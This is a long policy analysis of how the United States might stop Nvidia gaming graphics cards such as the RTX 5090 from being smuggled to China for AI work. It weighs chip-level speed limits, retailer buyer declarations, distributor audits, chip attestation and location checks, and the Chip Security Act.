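The starting date comes from Harmer (2022), *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*, and the halving of speed from Club386's *NiceHash LHRv3 unlock sets free GeForce RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB*. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* describes Nvidia's accidental release and reports that outside testers confirmed the full unlock. The two remaining models, which had a newer version of the limiter, had been on sale for only about four months when NiceHash recovered 90% of their speed. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* covers that recovery.

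The updated limiter thus worked fully for about three months and partly for another nine. A miner who bought a card in May 2021 and always used the best available software lost an average of about 35% of the card's mining speed over the first year. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, four months after the full unlock, so the limiter restricted miners for much of the time it mattered. Its benefit to players is harder to judge. While the limiter was losing its effect, graphics card prices were falling, and had been since at least the start of 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022).

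A fixed set could last longer than the mining limiter because it restricts the data that leaves the card, whatever the calculation is, while the limiter had to recognize one kind of calculation. Making each card its own set also avoids a weakness that O'Gara and colleagues found in larger groups, where a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between groups for all the others. With single-card sets, an attacker would have to compromise every card.

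In other ways, an AI limit would be harder to protect. Miners defeated the limiter with software that anyone could download, and software exploiting a flaw in an AI limit's firmware could spread just as easily. Companies that want to train AI models have more money than most miners. Chinese workshops already take cards apart and run them with modified firmware, so they would have the access and skills to look for flaws. A limit would need to be built into the chip to have much chance of lasting for years.

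### Whether cost and delay would be enough

Supporters of a limit can reply that it would be useful even if buyers could get around it, since export controls rarely make anything impossible. A buyer who needs twice as many cards for the same job also needs twice the power, space and suppliers. In the earlier example of 100,000 RTX 5090s at about $5,000 each, if a limit halved the cards' speed, the buyer would need another 100,000 cards, costing about $500 million, to finish the job in the same time.

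Prices in China suggest that halving gaming cards' training speed could leave buyers who can still get B300 servers with little reason to train on gaming cards. At the June black-market price of a B300 server, a blower-cooled RTX 5090 provides less than twice as much 16-bit training speed per dollar as the server, so halving the card's speed would remove its advantage. But if the server's price has since risen to $2.8 million, the limit would have to cut the card's speed by almost 80% to have the same effect.

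This reply works for training but not for inference, where a cap on communication adds almost no cost. It also works only for cards that have the limit, which the RTX 4090s and 5090s already in China lack. Developers could keep using those cards for years after limited ones go on sale. A year of delay matters a lot if AI developers urgently need the hardware, but less if they can spend that year training on older cards.

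### What a limit would have to restrict in 2026

BIS's 2023 offer would miss most of the gaming cards that Chinese companies buy, because an exemption gives Nvidia a reason to add the limit only to cards that are controlled. Nvidia might add it to the RTX 5090 in return for easier exports, if BIS also lifted the separate bandwidth restriction, but the RTX 5090 D V2 already needs no US license. To reach the lawful cards that make up most of the supply, BIS would have to make the limit a condition of the exemption for cards below 4,800 TPP. Nvidia would then have to either add the limit to ordinary gaming cards worldwide or design separate chips for China.

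The limit would also have to cover all data that leaves the chip, including data that passes through the host computer. A rule against fast links between cards would change nothing, because Nvidia has already removed those links from its gaming cards. The limit could not depend on the circuit board either, because workshops replace it.

Finally, it would have to restrict splitting large models across cards, since inference is now a major reason to buy them. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 proposal for data centers, would limit each group of machines to what it needs to run models up to a certain size. For a model as large as Anthropic's Fable, which Lucid estimates has 6 trillion weights, that means a rack of 72 data center GPUs. At 4 bits per weight, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 94 RTX 5090s, leaving no room for text.

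Capping each gaming card's communication with other cards at about 1 MB per second would make it impractical to split such a large model across them. The cap would not affect a model with 32 billion weights, which fits on one RTX 5090. Workshops could also avoid the cap for larger models by adding memory to each card, since a card with 96 GB could hold up to 192 billion weights at 4 bits each. A limit on joint use would therefore also need a limit on the memory each chip can address.

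## Checking buyers and bulk orders in shops and distribution

A limit built into the chip would affect only cards not yet made. Sellers can check buyers now, and at least one American shop has started to. These checks don't affect cards that Nvidia can legally ship to China, which make up most of the supply there. But Nvidia needs a license to ship the RTX 5090 to China, so almost every RTX 5090 in a Chinese workshop passed through a seller who could have asked where it was going.

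### Who knows the buyer

Nvidia sells most of its gaming chips to board makers such as Asus, MSI and Zotac, which build cards under their own brands. Distributors buy the cards in bulk and sell them to shops and to system builders, the companies that assemble complete PCs. The table shows the path of an RTX 5090 along this chain.

| Sale | What the seller knows about the buyer | What US export law requires |
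|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to board maker | A long-term partner under contract | A license or an exception if the chip goes to a restricted country |
| Board maker to distributor | The distributor, but seldom its customers | The same, including for many shipments between foreign countries |
| Distributor to shop or system builder | Company name, address, payments and past orders | No license within the United States, but no sale with knowledge of a coming illegal export |
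| Shop or system builder to the public | Often only a payment card | The same as for the distributor |
| Owner to second-hand buyer | Perhaps a username and a meeting place | The same, and an owner who mails the card to China becomes the exporter and needs a license |

Distributors are the last sellers in the supply chain that regularly handle hundreds of cards at a time and know each company they sell to. After that, the cards spread among thousands of people nobody has vetted.

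Cards can also disappear before they reach a distributor. Khan's *User Receives A Bunch Of Backpacks Inside GeForce RTX 5090 Box* describes a customer who opened a new RTX 5090 box and found backpacks. The retailer, Micro Center, found 32 such boxes and said someone had tampered with them at Zotac's factory in China. The missing cards were probably worth more than $90,000. Their whereabouts are unknown, but checks on shoppers would not have prevented the loss.

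### What counts as knowledge

A sale inside the United States is not an export, so a shop in California needs no license to sell an RTX 5090 to a local customer. However, the export regulations forbid anyone to sell a controlled product knowing that someone intends to export it illegally. Awareness that this is highly probable counts as knowledge, and BIS can infer it if a seller ignores known facts or deliberately avoids learning the facts. *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden Era AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Reed Smith, calls deliberately avoiding the facts "self-blinding" and warns of civil and criminal penalties.

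Under BIS's general guidance on knowing your customer, a seller who sees no warning signs may take the customer's word and has no duty to investigate. A shop can therefore sell one card to a stranger without asking questions. If the stranger wants 40 cards, offers cash and gives a freight company's address for delivery, the shop has to get a convincing explanation or refuse the sale.

In May 2025 BIS added advice for AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The legal alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the guidance covers both chips in the stricter tier of the controls and products containing those chips. It therefore applies to the RTX 4090 and 5090 but not to the RTX 5090 D V2.

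The guidance has two parts, a list of warning signs and a list of steps for sellers to take. The warning signs include:

- a customer that began buying advanced chips only after the October 2022 controls
- missing information about the final user or the location of its headquarters
- a data center that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run the hardware.

BIS wants sellers to find out when a new customer was founded, who owns it and what it will do with the chips. Distributors can do this with company records, but shops can do little of it because they sell to individuals, such as students buying PCs. The older general list of warning signs suits shops better. It includes customers who pay cash for expensive goods, order products that don't fit their business, or avoid saying whether the goods will stay in the country.

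The guidance is only advice, but ignoring it is risky because a seller will find it harder to argue that a warning sign meant nothing once BIS has published it. In *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, Hughes Hubbard interprets the agency's May 2025 publications as preparation for more cases against companies that should have realized what was likely to happen.

### The Micro Center declaration

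Micro Center is an American electronics chain with about 30 stores. Around the end of September 2026, its store in Tustin, California, began asking RTX 5090 buyers to sign an "advanced computing product purchaser declaration". The practice became public when the Reddit user Krothic bought a prebuilt PC with the card and posted a photo of the form. According to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form*, the manager also scanned Krothic's driver's license and said the procedure was two days old.

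Buyers enter their legal name, home address, phone number, email address and government photo ID. The form also has fields for the end user, if different, the place of installation and the intended use. Buyers then declare that the product is for their own personal or business use in the United States, or that they have correctly named the person who will use it. They also promise, under the words "NO EXPORT – NO EXCEPTIONS", that it will stay in the country. Niederste-Berg reports in *Kein Export, keine Ausnahme* that the requirement covers both single cards and complete PCs.

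Buyers promise not to take the card out of the United States at all, although an American can lawfully send an RTX 5090 to Canada or Britain without a license.

Reports differ on whether buyers may resell the card within the United States. Kotzer (2026), in *RTX 5090 Buyer Asked To Sign A Resale Loyalty Pledge*, read the form as a ban on reselling the card or even giving it away. But Jornal 24 Horas' *Loja nos EUA obriga cliente a assinar termo concordando em não exportar* (2026) gives the wording in Portuguese, and it refers to buyers who intend to export, resell or transfer the product "or in any other way" cause it to leave the United States. TechSpot's paraphrase has the same structure. This wording more naturally means that an owner may sell the card to another American, as long as the sale is not a step toward sending it abroad.

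The reports also conflict about serial numbers. In HardverFokusz.hu's *Exporttilalom* (2026), the manager says that the hardware can be traced by serial number and that the buyer accepts criminal liability. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026) and Jornal 24 Horas both report that the form does not record the serial number. The published photograph settles what the form records, since the fields that reporters list from it do not include a serial number. The manager may have meant that Micro Center records serial numbers at the till, as electronics shops often do with expensive goods to catch fraudulent returns, but no public evidence confirms this. The criminal liability comes from export law, so it would apply even to a smuggler who had not signed the form.

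It is also unclear whether all Micro Center stores use the form. The only documented case is from the Tustin store. Other Reddit users described similar questioning elsewhere, and one recalled filling in a longer form at a different retailer in the summer of 2025. The form carries the chain's name, not the store's, which suggests, but does not prove, a company policy.

No known law requires the declaration. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) says it follows federal guidance against diversion but is not a federal mandate, which fits the regulations. Micro Center may simply want evidence that it acted in good faith. Signed forms would help if investigators traced smuggled cards to one of its stores, but they would not excuse a manager who had ignored obvious warning signs.

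Micro Center has not explained any of this, and had not replied to Tom's Hardware when the story spread in early October. If the manager's dates are right, the form came into use before or around the October 1 arrest in the $300 million Earthmade case, so publicity about that case is unlikely to have prompted it.

The form may also have applied to few sales. By mid-October, the retailer was listing the card as "Not Carried", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 disappears from Micro Center*. Lilly (2026) reported in *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?* that Nvidia's Jeff Fisher then denied rumors that the company had discontinued the card but acknowledged tight supply.

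### How buyers reacted

Krothic wrote, "Had no problem doing so but thought it was interesting." Others in the discussion welcomed the form because they expected it to put off scalpers, who buy scarce cards to resell at a profit. Critics called it annoying or pointless, according to TechRadar's *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form*.

Some complaints were about other checks. The most popular comment came from a customer who said a manager had demanded proof, with photographs, that they played games. Two others said Micro Center had refused to sell them an RTX 5090 because they had bought one before. If that is company policy, it is a much tougher rule than the form, because signing a false promise is easier than passing as a new customer.

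These reactions come from people who chose to comment on a forum for the chain's fans, so they do not show how common each opinion is. But some buyers, who cannot tell a smuggler from a scalper in line, judge the checks partly by whether they make scarce cards easier to get.

### What it takes to divert 1,790 cards

A data center needs 1,790 RTX 5090s to exceed the limit in BIS's November 2026 rule. If shops sell only one card per person, a smuggler has to recruit 1,790 buyers to get that many, but a dishonest distributor can divert them all in one order.

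Accomplices are a risk to the smuggler because any of them may talk or attract attention. Suppose each purchase has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the scheme. The table shows how the risk adds up over many purchases.

| Route | Purchases or people needed | Chance that at least one exposes the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| One card per person | 1,790 | 83% |
| Five cards per person | 358 | 30% |
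| Orders of 50 cards | 36 | 4% |
| One distributor order | 1 | 0.1% |

The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption, but a strict limit of one card per person makes large schemes fragile. Shops have found such limits hard to enforce. Micro Center sold the card only in stores when it launched in January 2025, and limited each customer to one on the first day. In a later complaint on the company's forum, *I Need To Vent...Please MC Help Us*, a customer described losing out three times to the same four people, one of whom had just secured his fifth RTX 5090. According to the complaint, he had put his purchase voucher up for resale before he entered the store. If each buyer can get five cards, a smuggler needs only a fifth as many people.

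Recruiting buyers is a bigger obstacle than money. At the October price of about $7,000, the 1,790 cards cost $12.5 million, and paying each buyer $200 would add less than 3%. The high price may deter smugglers from buying in shops more than the form does. A blower-cooled RTX 5090 sold for about $5,000 in China when JD listed it, so unless Chinese prices have since risen by more than 40%, a trader who pays $7,000 in an American shop loses money. Buying complete PCs and removing the cards could be cheaper, since TechSpot found that a PC often costs less than the card on its own. Buying from a distributor at wholesale prices would be better still for a smuggler.

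Catching one false buyer also stops few cards from being smuggled. If shop checks stopped 5% of the false buyers, the smuggler would lose about 90 of the 1,790 cards and could recruit replacements. If an audit had a 25% chance of catching the dishonest distributor before shipment, it would stop about 450 cards on average and could close the route for good. The audit would also inconvenience fewer people. If American shops sold 300,000 RTX 5090s a year and each form took five minutes, staff would spend 25,000 hours a year on forms, roughly the working hours of 12 full-time auditors.

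Checks are therefore most effective at the distributor. Shop limits are still useful as a second barrier, because without them a smuggler who can no longer buy from a distributor could send a few people to buy large numbers of cards in shops.

### What happened with cold medicine

The United States has tried identity checks on buyers of another ordinary product with a criminal use, the decongestant pseudoephedrine, which can be used to make methamphetamine. Under a federal law that took full effect in September 2006, shops keep it behind the counter, check photo ID and record each sale. A customer can buy at most 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. Many states had already introduced limits.

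Methamphetamine lab incidents reported by police and other agencies fell from roughly 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, then rose to around 15,000 by 2010. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, attributed the rebound to a simpler production method and to "smurfing", in which groups of people each buy the legal amount at several shops. It found in 2013 that electronic purchase-tracking systems had not reduced lab incidents overall. Incidents fell much further in Oregon, which required a prescription, though the decline there began before that rule.

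The economists Carlos Dobkin, Nancy Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg estimated in 2014 that restrictions on sales cut the number of methamphetamine labs by 36%. They found no sign that people used less of the drug, since large producers, many of them in Mexico, could supply it instead. Chinese AI companies could likewise replace smuggled RTX 5090s with lawful workstation cards, if they can get enough.

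The comparison has limits. Methamphetamine producers use up their ingredients and have to keep buying, so a monthly cap keeps restraining them. A graphics card works for years, so a smuggler who has gathered 1,790 of them can stop. Cards also have a large, lawful second-hand market, which cold medicine lacks. On the other hand, a box of cold pills costs a few dollars, while the organizer has to give each false buyer of an RTX 5090 thousands of dollars, and the buyer might keep the card.

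The legal basis differs too. Pharmacies all apply the same limits and can share purchase records, whereas one electronics chain can only refuse its own customers, who can try another shop. Police could also count labs to see whether the law was working, but nobody can count the RTX 5090s in Chinese servers, so a government that required ID for graphics cards might never learn whether the rule worked.

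### Registers, audits and reports

A serial-number register would link each card to its first buyer. Zotac has tried this with ten RTX 5080s. According to TechPowerUp, it offered them to members of its online community, recorded their serial numbers and threatened to penalize anyone who resold one at a higher price. Such a threat can deter scalpers, whose listings are public. It works less well against smugglers, because a first buyer can always claim to have sold the card to a stranger for cash.

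Printed serial numbers can also fade. Liu (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly denies RTX 5090 warranty over faded serial number*, describes an owner who said that Nvidia had rejected a warranty claim because the number on the card's metal bracket had become unreadable. Other customers reported the same problem. The printed number also stays with the old card when a workshop moves the chip to a new board. A register is therefore more useful for showing where cards left the lawful supply chain than for identifying them in a Chinese data center.

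Comparing serial numbers is a good way to audit distributors. An auditor checks the serial numbers a distributor received against those it still has in stock and those its customers confirm receiving. If a distributor bought 5,000 cards, holds 10 and can document the sale of 3,200 to real shops, it must account for the other 1,790. The auditor has to contact some of the shops directly, since a dishonest distributor can invent customers.

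Distributors could also report large orders, as American banks report cash transactions above $10,000. A threshold of 50 cards a month would keep ordinary gamers out of the reports. A smuggler could split 1,790 cards into 37 orders of 49 or fewer, so BIS would need to add up orders that share an address, an owner or a source of payment. Morrison Foerster notes that the agency already relies on such reports for the November rule's exemption of US-headquartered companies abroad.

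A declaration takes little effort to collect, but it gives the seller evidence only if the seller reads it. If the shop files the form unread, it mainly protects the shop. Someone has to notice when, for example, 30 buyers in one month give the same installation address.

### What IAPS recommends

IAPS puts most of the responsibility on BIS and on exporters, and none of its recommendations asks shops to check individual customers. It wants BIS to keep the marketing test until someone designs a technical one that chipmakers cannot easily exploit, and meanwhile to monitor where consumer GPUs go and whether buyers use them for large AI jobs. It has three proposals for the license exception that lets some gaming cards go to China:

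- BIS should refuse it for companies on its restricted list and for others closely tied to them through ownership or partnerships.
- BIS should refuse it for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI jobs.
- Exporters should get it only if they commit to proper checks on their customers.

IAPS also asks Congress to make clear that BIS must restrict gaming cards if they threaten national security, and to raise the agency's budget from $191 million to $223 million for fiscal year 2025. In addition to its proposals on warranties, customer support and card design, IAPS wants GPU makers to stop exporting high-end cards to a distributor when there is a reasonable risk that they will end up in a data center.

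Making checks a condition of the exception is the best of these ideas. A few companies dominate the market, and each would lose sales if BIS withdrew the exception, so BIS could influence the whole distribution chain through them. Nvidia, for example, could require distributors to keep serial records and accept audits.

License exceptions apply only to exports. An American company needs neither a license nor an exception to sell RTX 5090s from its warehouse to another American company, and the prosecuted schemes usually begin with such sales. To cover them, BIS would have to make exporters impose the same terms on their domestic distributors, or write a new rule. BIS has partly tightened checks on exports with its November rule, which requires "robust due diligence" from chip exporters, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

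More duties also mean more work for small sellers without an export lawyer. Powers (2026) notes in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. A distributor who cannot get a clear answer from BIS may refuse customers who look unusual, including honest ones.

### Privacy, resale and small AI users

The Tustin form creates a list of people who own a $7,000 card, with their home addresses and, in some cases, the card's exact location, which would be useful to burglars. Micro Center has not publicly explained how long it keeps the forms or who can see them. California law also allows a business to scan a driver's license only for certain reasons, such as meeting a legal duty or preventing fraud. No law requires the declaration, so it is uncertain whether a promise not to export is a sufficient reason. A shop could avoid much of the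 risk by looking at the ID without copying it, and by deleting the form after a fixed period.

TechSpot asks what happens if the owner sells the PC years later and the next owner sends it abroad, or if a thief steals it and sends it abroad. Under export law, an owner who sells in good faith and sees no warning signs should not be liable. But the shop's records would list only the original owner, so investigators might start with that person. Keeping a receipt and the buyer's contact details would help. A register of every later sale would close this gap, but millions of people would have to report private sales of used computer parts.

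Purchase limits most affect people who use a few cards for AI. A startup or university lab might reasonably want eight RTX 5090s for a single machine. Under a lifetime limit of one card per person, it would have to send eight employees to the shop, which looks exactly like smuggling. A customer whose only card fails after the warranty ends could not buy a replacement at the same chain.

A separate purchasing process for businesses would solve most of this. A lab could register once with its address and tax number, then buy up to, say, 16 cards a year, with an occasional visit or video call to confirm that it still has them. A smuggler could set up fake labs, but collecting 1,790 cards in a year would take 112 of them, each with records an auditor could check.

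## Putting location checks and identity features on gaming cards

When a workshop moves a gaming card's chip to a new board, the serial number stays with the old board, but a secret key inside the chip would move with it. Nvidia already builds such keys into its data center chips and gives customers a tool that uses them to help locate the chips. Gaming cards contain some of the same technology, but Nvidia does not offer these checks for them, and the bills in Congress that would require location checks do not cover them.

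### What a GeForce card already contains

A recent GeForce card runs only firmware signed by Nvidia for its most sensitive functions. Nvidia introduced this restriction with the GTX 900 series in 2014. When the card starts, code built permanently into the chip checks the signature and rejects any altered file. Cards since the RTX 20 series also contain what Nvidia's Linux driver documentation calls a GPU System Processor, a small computer that starts and manages the rest of the chip. A security processor verifies that computer's firmware before it runs.

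Each GPU also has a unique number, which owners can display with Nvidia's nvidia-smi tool. The number doesn't match any label on the card and appears to come from the chip, so it probably stays the same if the card is rebuilt. But it is weak evidence of identity because a modified driver could report any number. To prove its identity, a chip has to sign a fresh random number with a secret key that never leaves the chip.

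Signed firmware has not stopped workshops from doubling the RTX 4090's memory. Either the signature doesn't protect the memory settings, or the workshops have a correctly signed file that works on their boards.

### How data center chips prove their identity

The H100 was Nvidia's first GPU with confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data so that even the cloud company renting out the chip cannot read it. The customer first has to know that the chip is genuine and runs unaltered firmware. Attestation provides that proof:

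1. A verification service sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip calculates digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings, adds the random number and signs the result with a key that Nvidia installed at the factory.
3. Software on the server collects this report from the Nvidia driver and passes it on, as Intel describes in the documentation for its own verification service.
4. The service checks the signature against Nvidia's certificate and compares the fingerprints with Nvidia's reference values.

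Attestation works only with the combinations of GPU, firmware and driver listed in Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. Nvidia supports confidential computing on the H100 and later data center chips and on the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000, but not on GeForce cards.

The RTX 5090 uses the same type of chip as the RTX PRO 6000, so it probably contains the necessary circuits, and Nvidia might be able to turn them on with new firmware. That would work only if Nvidia also installed keys in the gaming chips and kept the matching certificates, and it has not said whether it did. The RTX 4090 is a harder case because no product with its type of chip offers confidential computing.

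Nvidia uses attestation to check the integrity of GPUs in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data center hardware. A small program on each server reports on the GPUs to a cloud service, which performs the check. The service is free for owners of data center GPUs, according to daily.dev, and its attestation works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The RTX 5090 gaming card also uses a Blackwell chip, but the service is not intended for its owners.

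Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

### Locating a PC by timing its replies

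Fleet Intelligence judges location partly from the time that messages take to arrive, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On a gaming PC, the strictest version of such a check would work like this:

1. A server at a known place sends the card a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
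4. The server calculates how far away the card could be.

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × speed of light

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a card after 8 milliseconds, the card is at most 1,200 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the card is not in Hainan or mainland China. The card is probably within 800 km, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. A cautious regulator would still use the full speed, since radio links come close to it.

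A virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer somewhere else, cannot defeat this check. It can give a PC in Shenzhen an apparent Singaporean internet address, but the detour makes the reply slower. To cheat, a smuggler would have to copy the key from the chip and put it in a device near the server.

A slow reply, however, does not prove that the card is far away. A PC 10 km from the Singapore server might take 25 milliseconds to answer over Wi-Fi and a busy cable connection. The formula would then allow the card to be anywhere within 3,750 km, including in Shenzhen. The chip also needs time to sign the number, and each unexplained millisecond adds 150 km to the possible distance.

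The check works much better in the United States. Los Angeles is more than 8,000 km from any part of China, so a signal needs at least 53 milliseconds to travel from there to China and back. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds therefore proves that a Californian gamer's card is not in China, even if the connection is mediocre. Home connections are least likely to be good enough for the check in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, which prosecutors say many smuggled shipments pass through.

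Voltgrid News reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A reply would have to arrive in about 0.2 milliseconds to prove that a card is within that distance. A data center with a direct fiber line might come close to that time, but a home connection would not, so the realistic aim for gaming PCs is to identify the country or region.

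### Usage licenses that run out

A renewable license limits how long a card works, wherever it is. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, who proposed the fixed set, also studied this idea under the name "offline licensing". On a gaming card it might work as follows:

1. The card comes with a license for a certain number of hours.
2. The chip counts the hours of use.
3. Before they run out, the owner's PC asks the licensing authority, perhaps Nvidia, for more.
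4. The authority checks whatever the rules require and signs a new license for that one chip.
5. The chip verifies the signature and adds the hours. Without a new license, it stops or slows down.

The owner of an offline PC could download the license on a phone and transfer it on a USB stick. A graphics card can count hours of use more easily than calendar days, because it has no battery and cannot track the date while the PC is off.

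Counting hours would also separate most players from AI companies. The table shows how long a license for 2,000 hours would last.

| User | Use per year | Time until the license runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Player, 3 hours a day | 1,095 hours | 22 months |
| 3D artist, 10 hours a day on 250 days | 2,500 hours | Almost 10 months |
| AI server that never stops | 8,760 hours | 83 days |

A smuggler's server would need a new license after less than three months, while a player might go almost two years without one. If the authority renewed every license automatically, the smuggler could just ask again. If it refused anyone who used 2,000 hours in three months, it would also refuse a student who trains models day and night on one lawfully bought card. The authority therefore needs a second check, such as proof of purchase or a timed reply, to decide whom to refuse.

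The count is also hard to protect. Processors like Nvidia's normally have no rewritable permanent memory of their own, so the obvious place to store the count is a memory chip on the board. A workshop could copy that chip's contents when the license is new and restore them when the license runs out. Nvidia could prevent this by building in fuses that the processor can burn out but never repair. If it burned one fuse every 100 hours, 500 fuses would cover 50,000 hours, or nearly six years of continuous use.

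### What changes when the card is in a home

A neocloud's servers are nearly always on and connected, and Nvidia has a contract with the company that runs them. If 50 of the company's 10,000 chips stop responding to location checks, Nvidia can ask why and withhold new hardware until it gets an explanation. But 10,000 gaming cards may have 10,000 owners, most of them unknown to Nvidia, and none has to explain why a PC is off.

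Home routers also block most connections that start from outside, so a location server could not normally contact a gaming PC. Software on the PC, probably Nvidia's driver, would have to start the check. An owner could block the check with a firewall or keep using an older driver. The only way to prevent owners from avoiding the check is to make the card stop working when the check fails, which would make it a kill switch as well.

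If the check has no such consequence, investigators have to work out why a card hasn't responded. Suppose there are a million RTX 5090s, of which 20,000 are in Chinese servers and never respond. If 5% of the others also fail to respond because their owners are offline, use a VPN or have slow connections, that adds 49,000 cards. Only 29% of the unresponsive cards would then be in China, and investigators would have no addresses for any of them.

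Resale causes similar problems. Unless owners register every sale, the system can't distinguish a second-hand buyer in another city from a thief or a smuggler's accomplice. With licenses, the buyer could also end up with a card that has only 30 hours left on its license and be unable to reach the seller. Used-card shops would have to check the license as well as the hardware.

False alarms would come mainly from people who move abroad with a desktop PC, rather than from people who travel with a gaming laptop. The strongest gaming laptops have slower chips than desktop cards with the same name. Nvidia advertises 1,824 AI TOPS for the laptop version of the RTX 5090, which gives a TPP of about 3,650, well below the 4,800 limit.

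### Why the feature has to be in the chip

Adding a security chip to the graphics card's board would cost Nvidia less than redesigning the GPU, but a workshop that moves the GPU to a new board would discard the security chip with the old one. A key stored in the GPU would be useful after the move only if the GPU itself did the signing and nobody could extract the key.

A license needs even more protection, because the chip itself must not work without one. If the driver or the board enforced this, a workshop would only have to replace that part to bypass the license. Location checks need less protection, since a smuggled card that stops responding at least drops off the list of cards known to be in permitted places.

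### How Congress dropped gaming cards

As introduced in May 2025 by Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, the U.S. House version of the *Chip Security Act* would have covered gaming cards. It applied to everything in entries 3A090 and 4A090 and some related categories, with no exception for consumer products. Within 180 days, every covered product, including an RTX 5090 bound for a shop in Toronto, would have needed location verification before export to any country. The Commerce Department would also have had to study ways to check what work a chip was doing and ways to alter illegally acquired chips.

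In July, a revised draft of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) doubled the deadline to one year and let the Commerce Secretary limit the law to products "marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". It also stated that nothing in the law directed the Secretary to require security features in other products, or to require kill switches, location checks built into hardware, or geofencing, which stops a device from working outside a permitted area.

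The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would add the measure to the annual defense bill. The amendment requires the Secretary to narrow the law to data center products, which the July draft only allowed. Its definitions also exclude products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". The amendment drops the studies of workload checks and of altering stolen chips.

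Even without that exclusion, two other provisions would weaken the measure for gaming cards. The measure does not apply to products inside the United States, where many diversion schemes start, so a smuggler could get an RTX 5090 with no location feature from a shop in California. It also does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so chips without a usable key would have to rely on software.

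The amendment lets the Secretary choose among several security mechanisms. The table shows how three of them would fit a gaming PC.

| Mechanism | In a data center | On a gaming PC |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audits or inventories | An inspector can count thousands of chips in one building | An inspector would have to visit people's homes |
| Regular statements by a trusted company that controls the chips | A cloud company can sign for all its hardware | No company controls the cards after sale |
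| Location checks by timed replies | Servers are online and have steady connections | The PC has to be on, online and close enough to a server |

Congress had practical reasons to leave gaming cards out, apart from any pressure from the industry. BIS can still act on its own, because the amendment preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law. For example, BIS could make an identity key in the chip a condition of the NAC exception for fast gaming cards.

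Two related bills have similar exclusions. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more power over chip exports. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got AI OVERWATCH into the Senate's defense bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell data center products for at least 18 months. The RTX 5090 is also from the Blackwell generation, but the exclusion for products outside the data center market would exempt it.

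### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Support for chip controls grew in November after allegations that a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider, had spied for China. Beijing denies the allegations. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

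On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the Chip Security Act, AI OVERWATCH and a bill on chipmaking equipment to the defense bill. Leaders expected to release the text within days, but Congress had not yet passed the bill. The defense bill has become law every year for decades, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

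Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports all three, said at a hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The tagging will not cover gaming cards unless the final text differs greatly from the June amendment.

### The dispute over tracking

Nvidia has publicly rejected any control that works against a card's owner. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a permanent control inside a chip is a weakness that hackers or hostile governments will eventually find. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip designed so that the US government would hold the keys. Researchers found flaws in it. Reber also rejected the comparison some people make between chip tracking and the features that locate or lock a lost phone,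 because phone owners choose and control those features.

Nvidia's tracking software followed the same principle at first. Wccftech reported that it could indicate the country a chip was in, that customers had to opt in, and that it had no kill switch. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* noted that it was only for data center GPUs. The November 2026 requirement goes further by making the software mandatory for neoclouds. Nvidia announced the requirement in the week its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before Congress, according to Dille's *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026).

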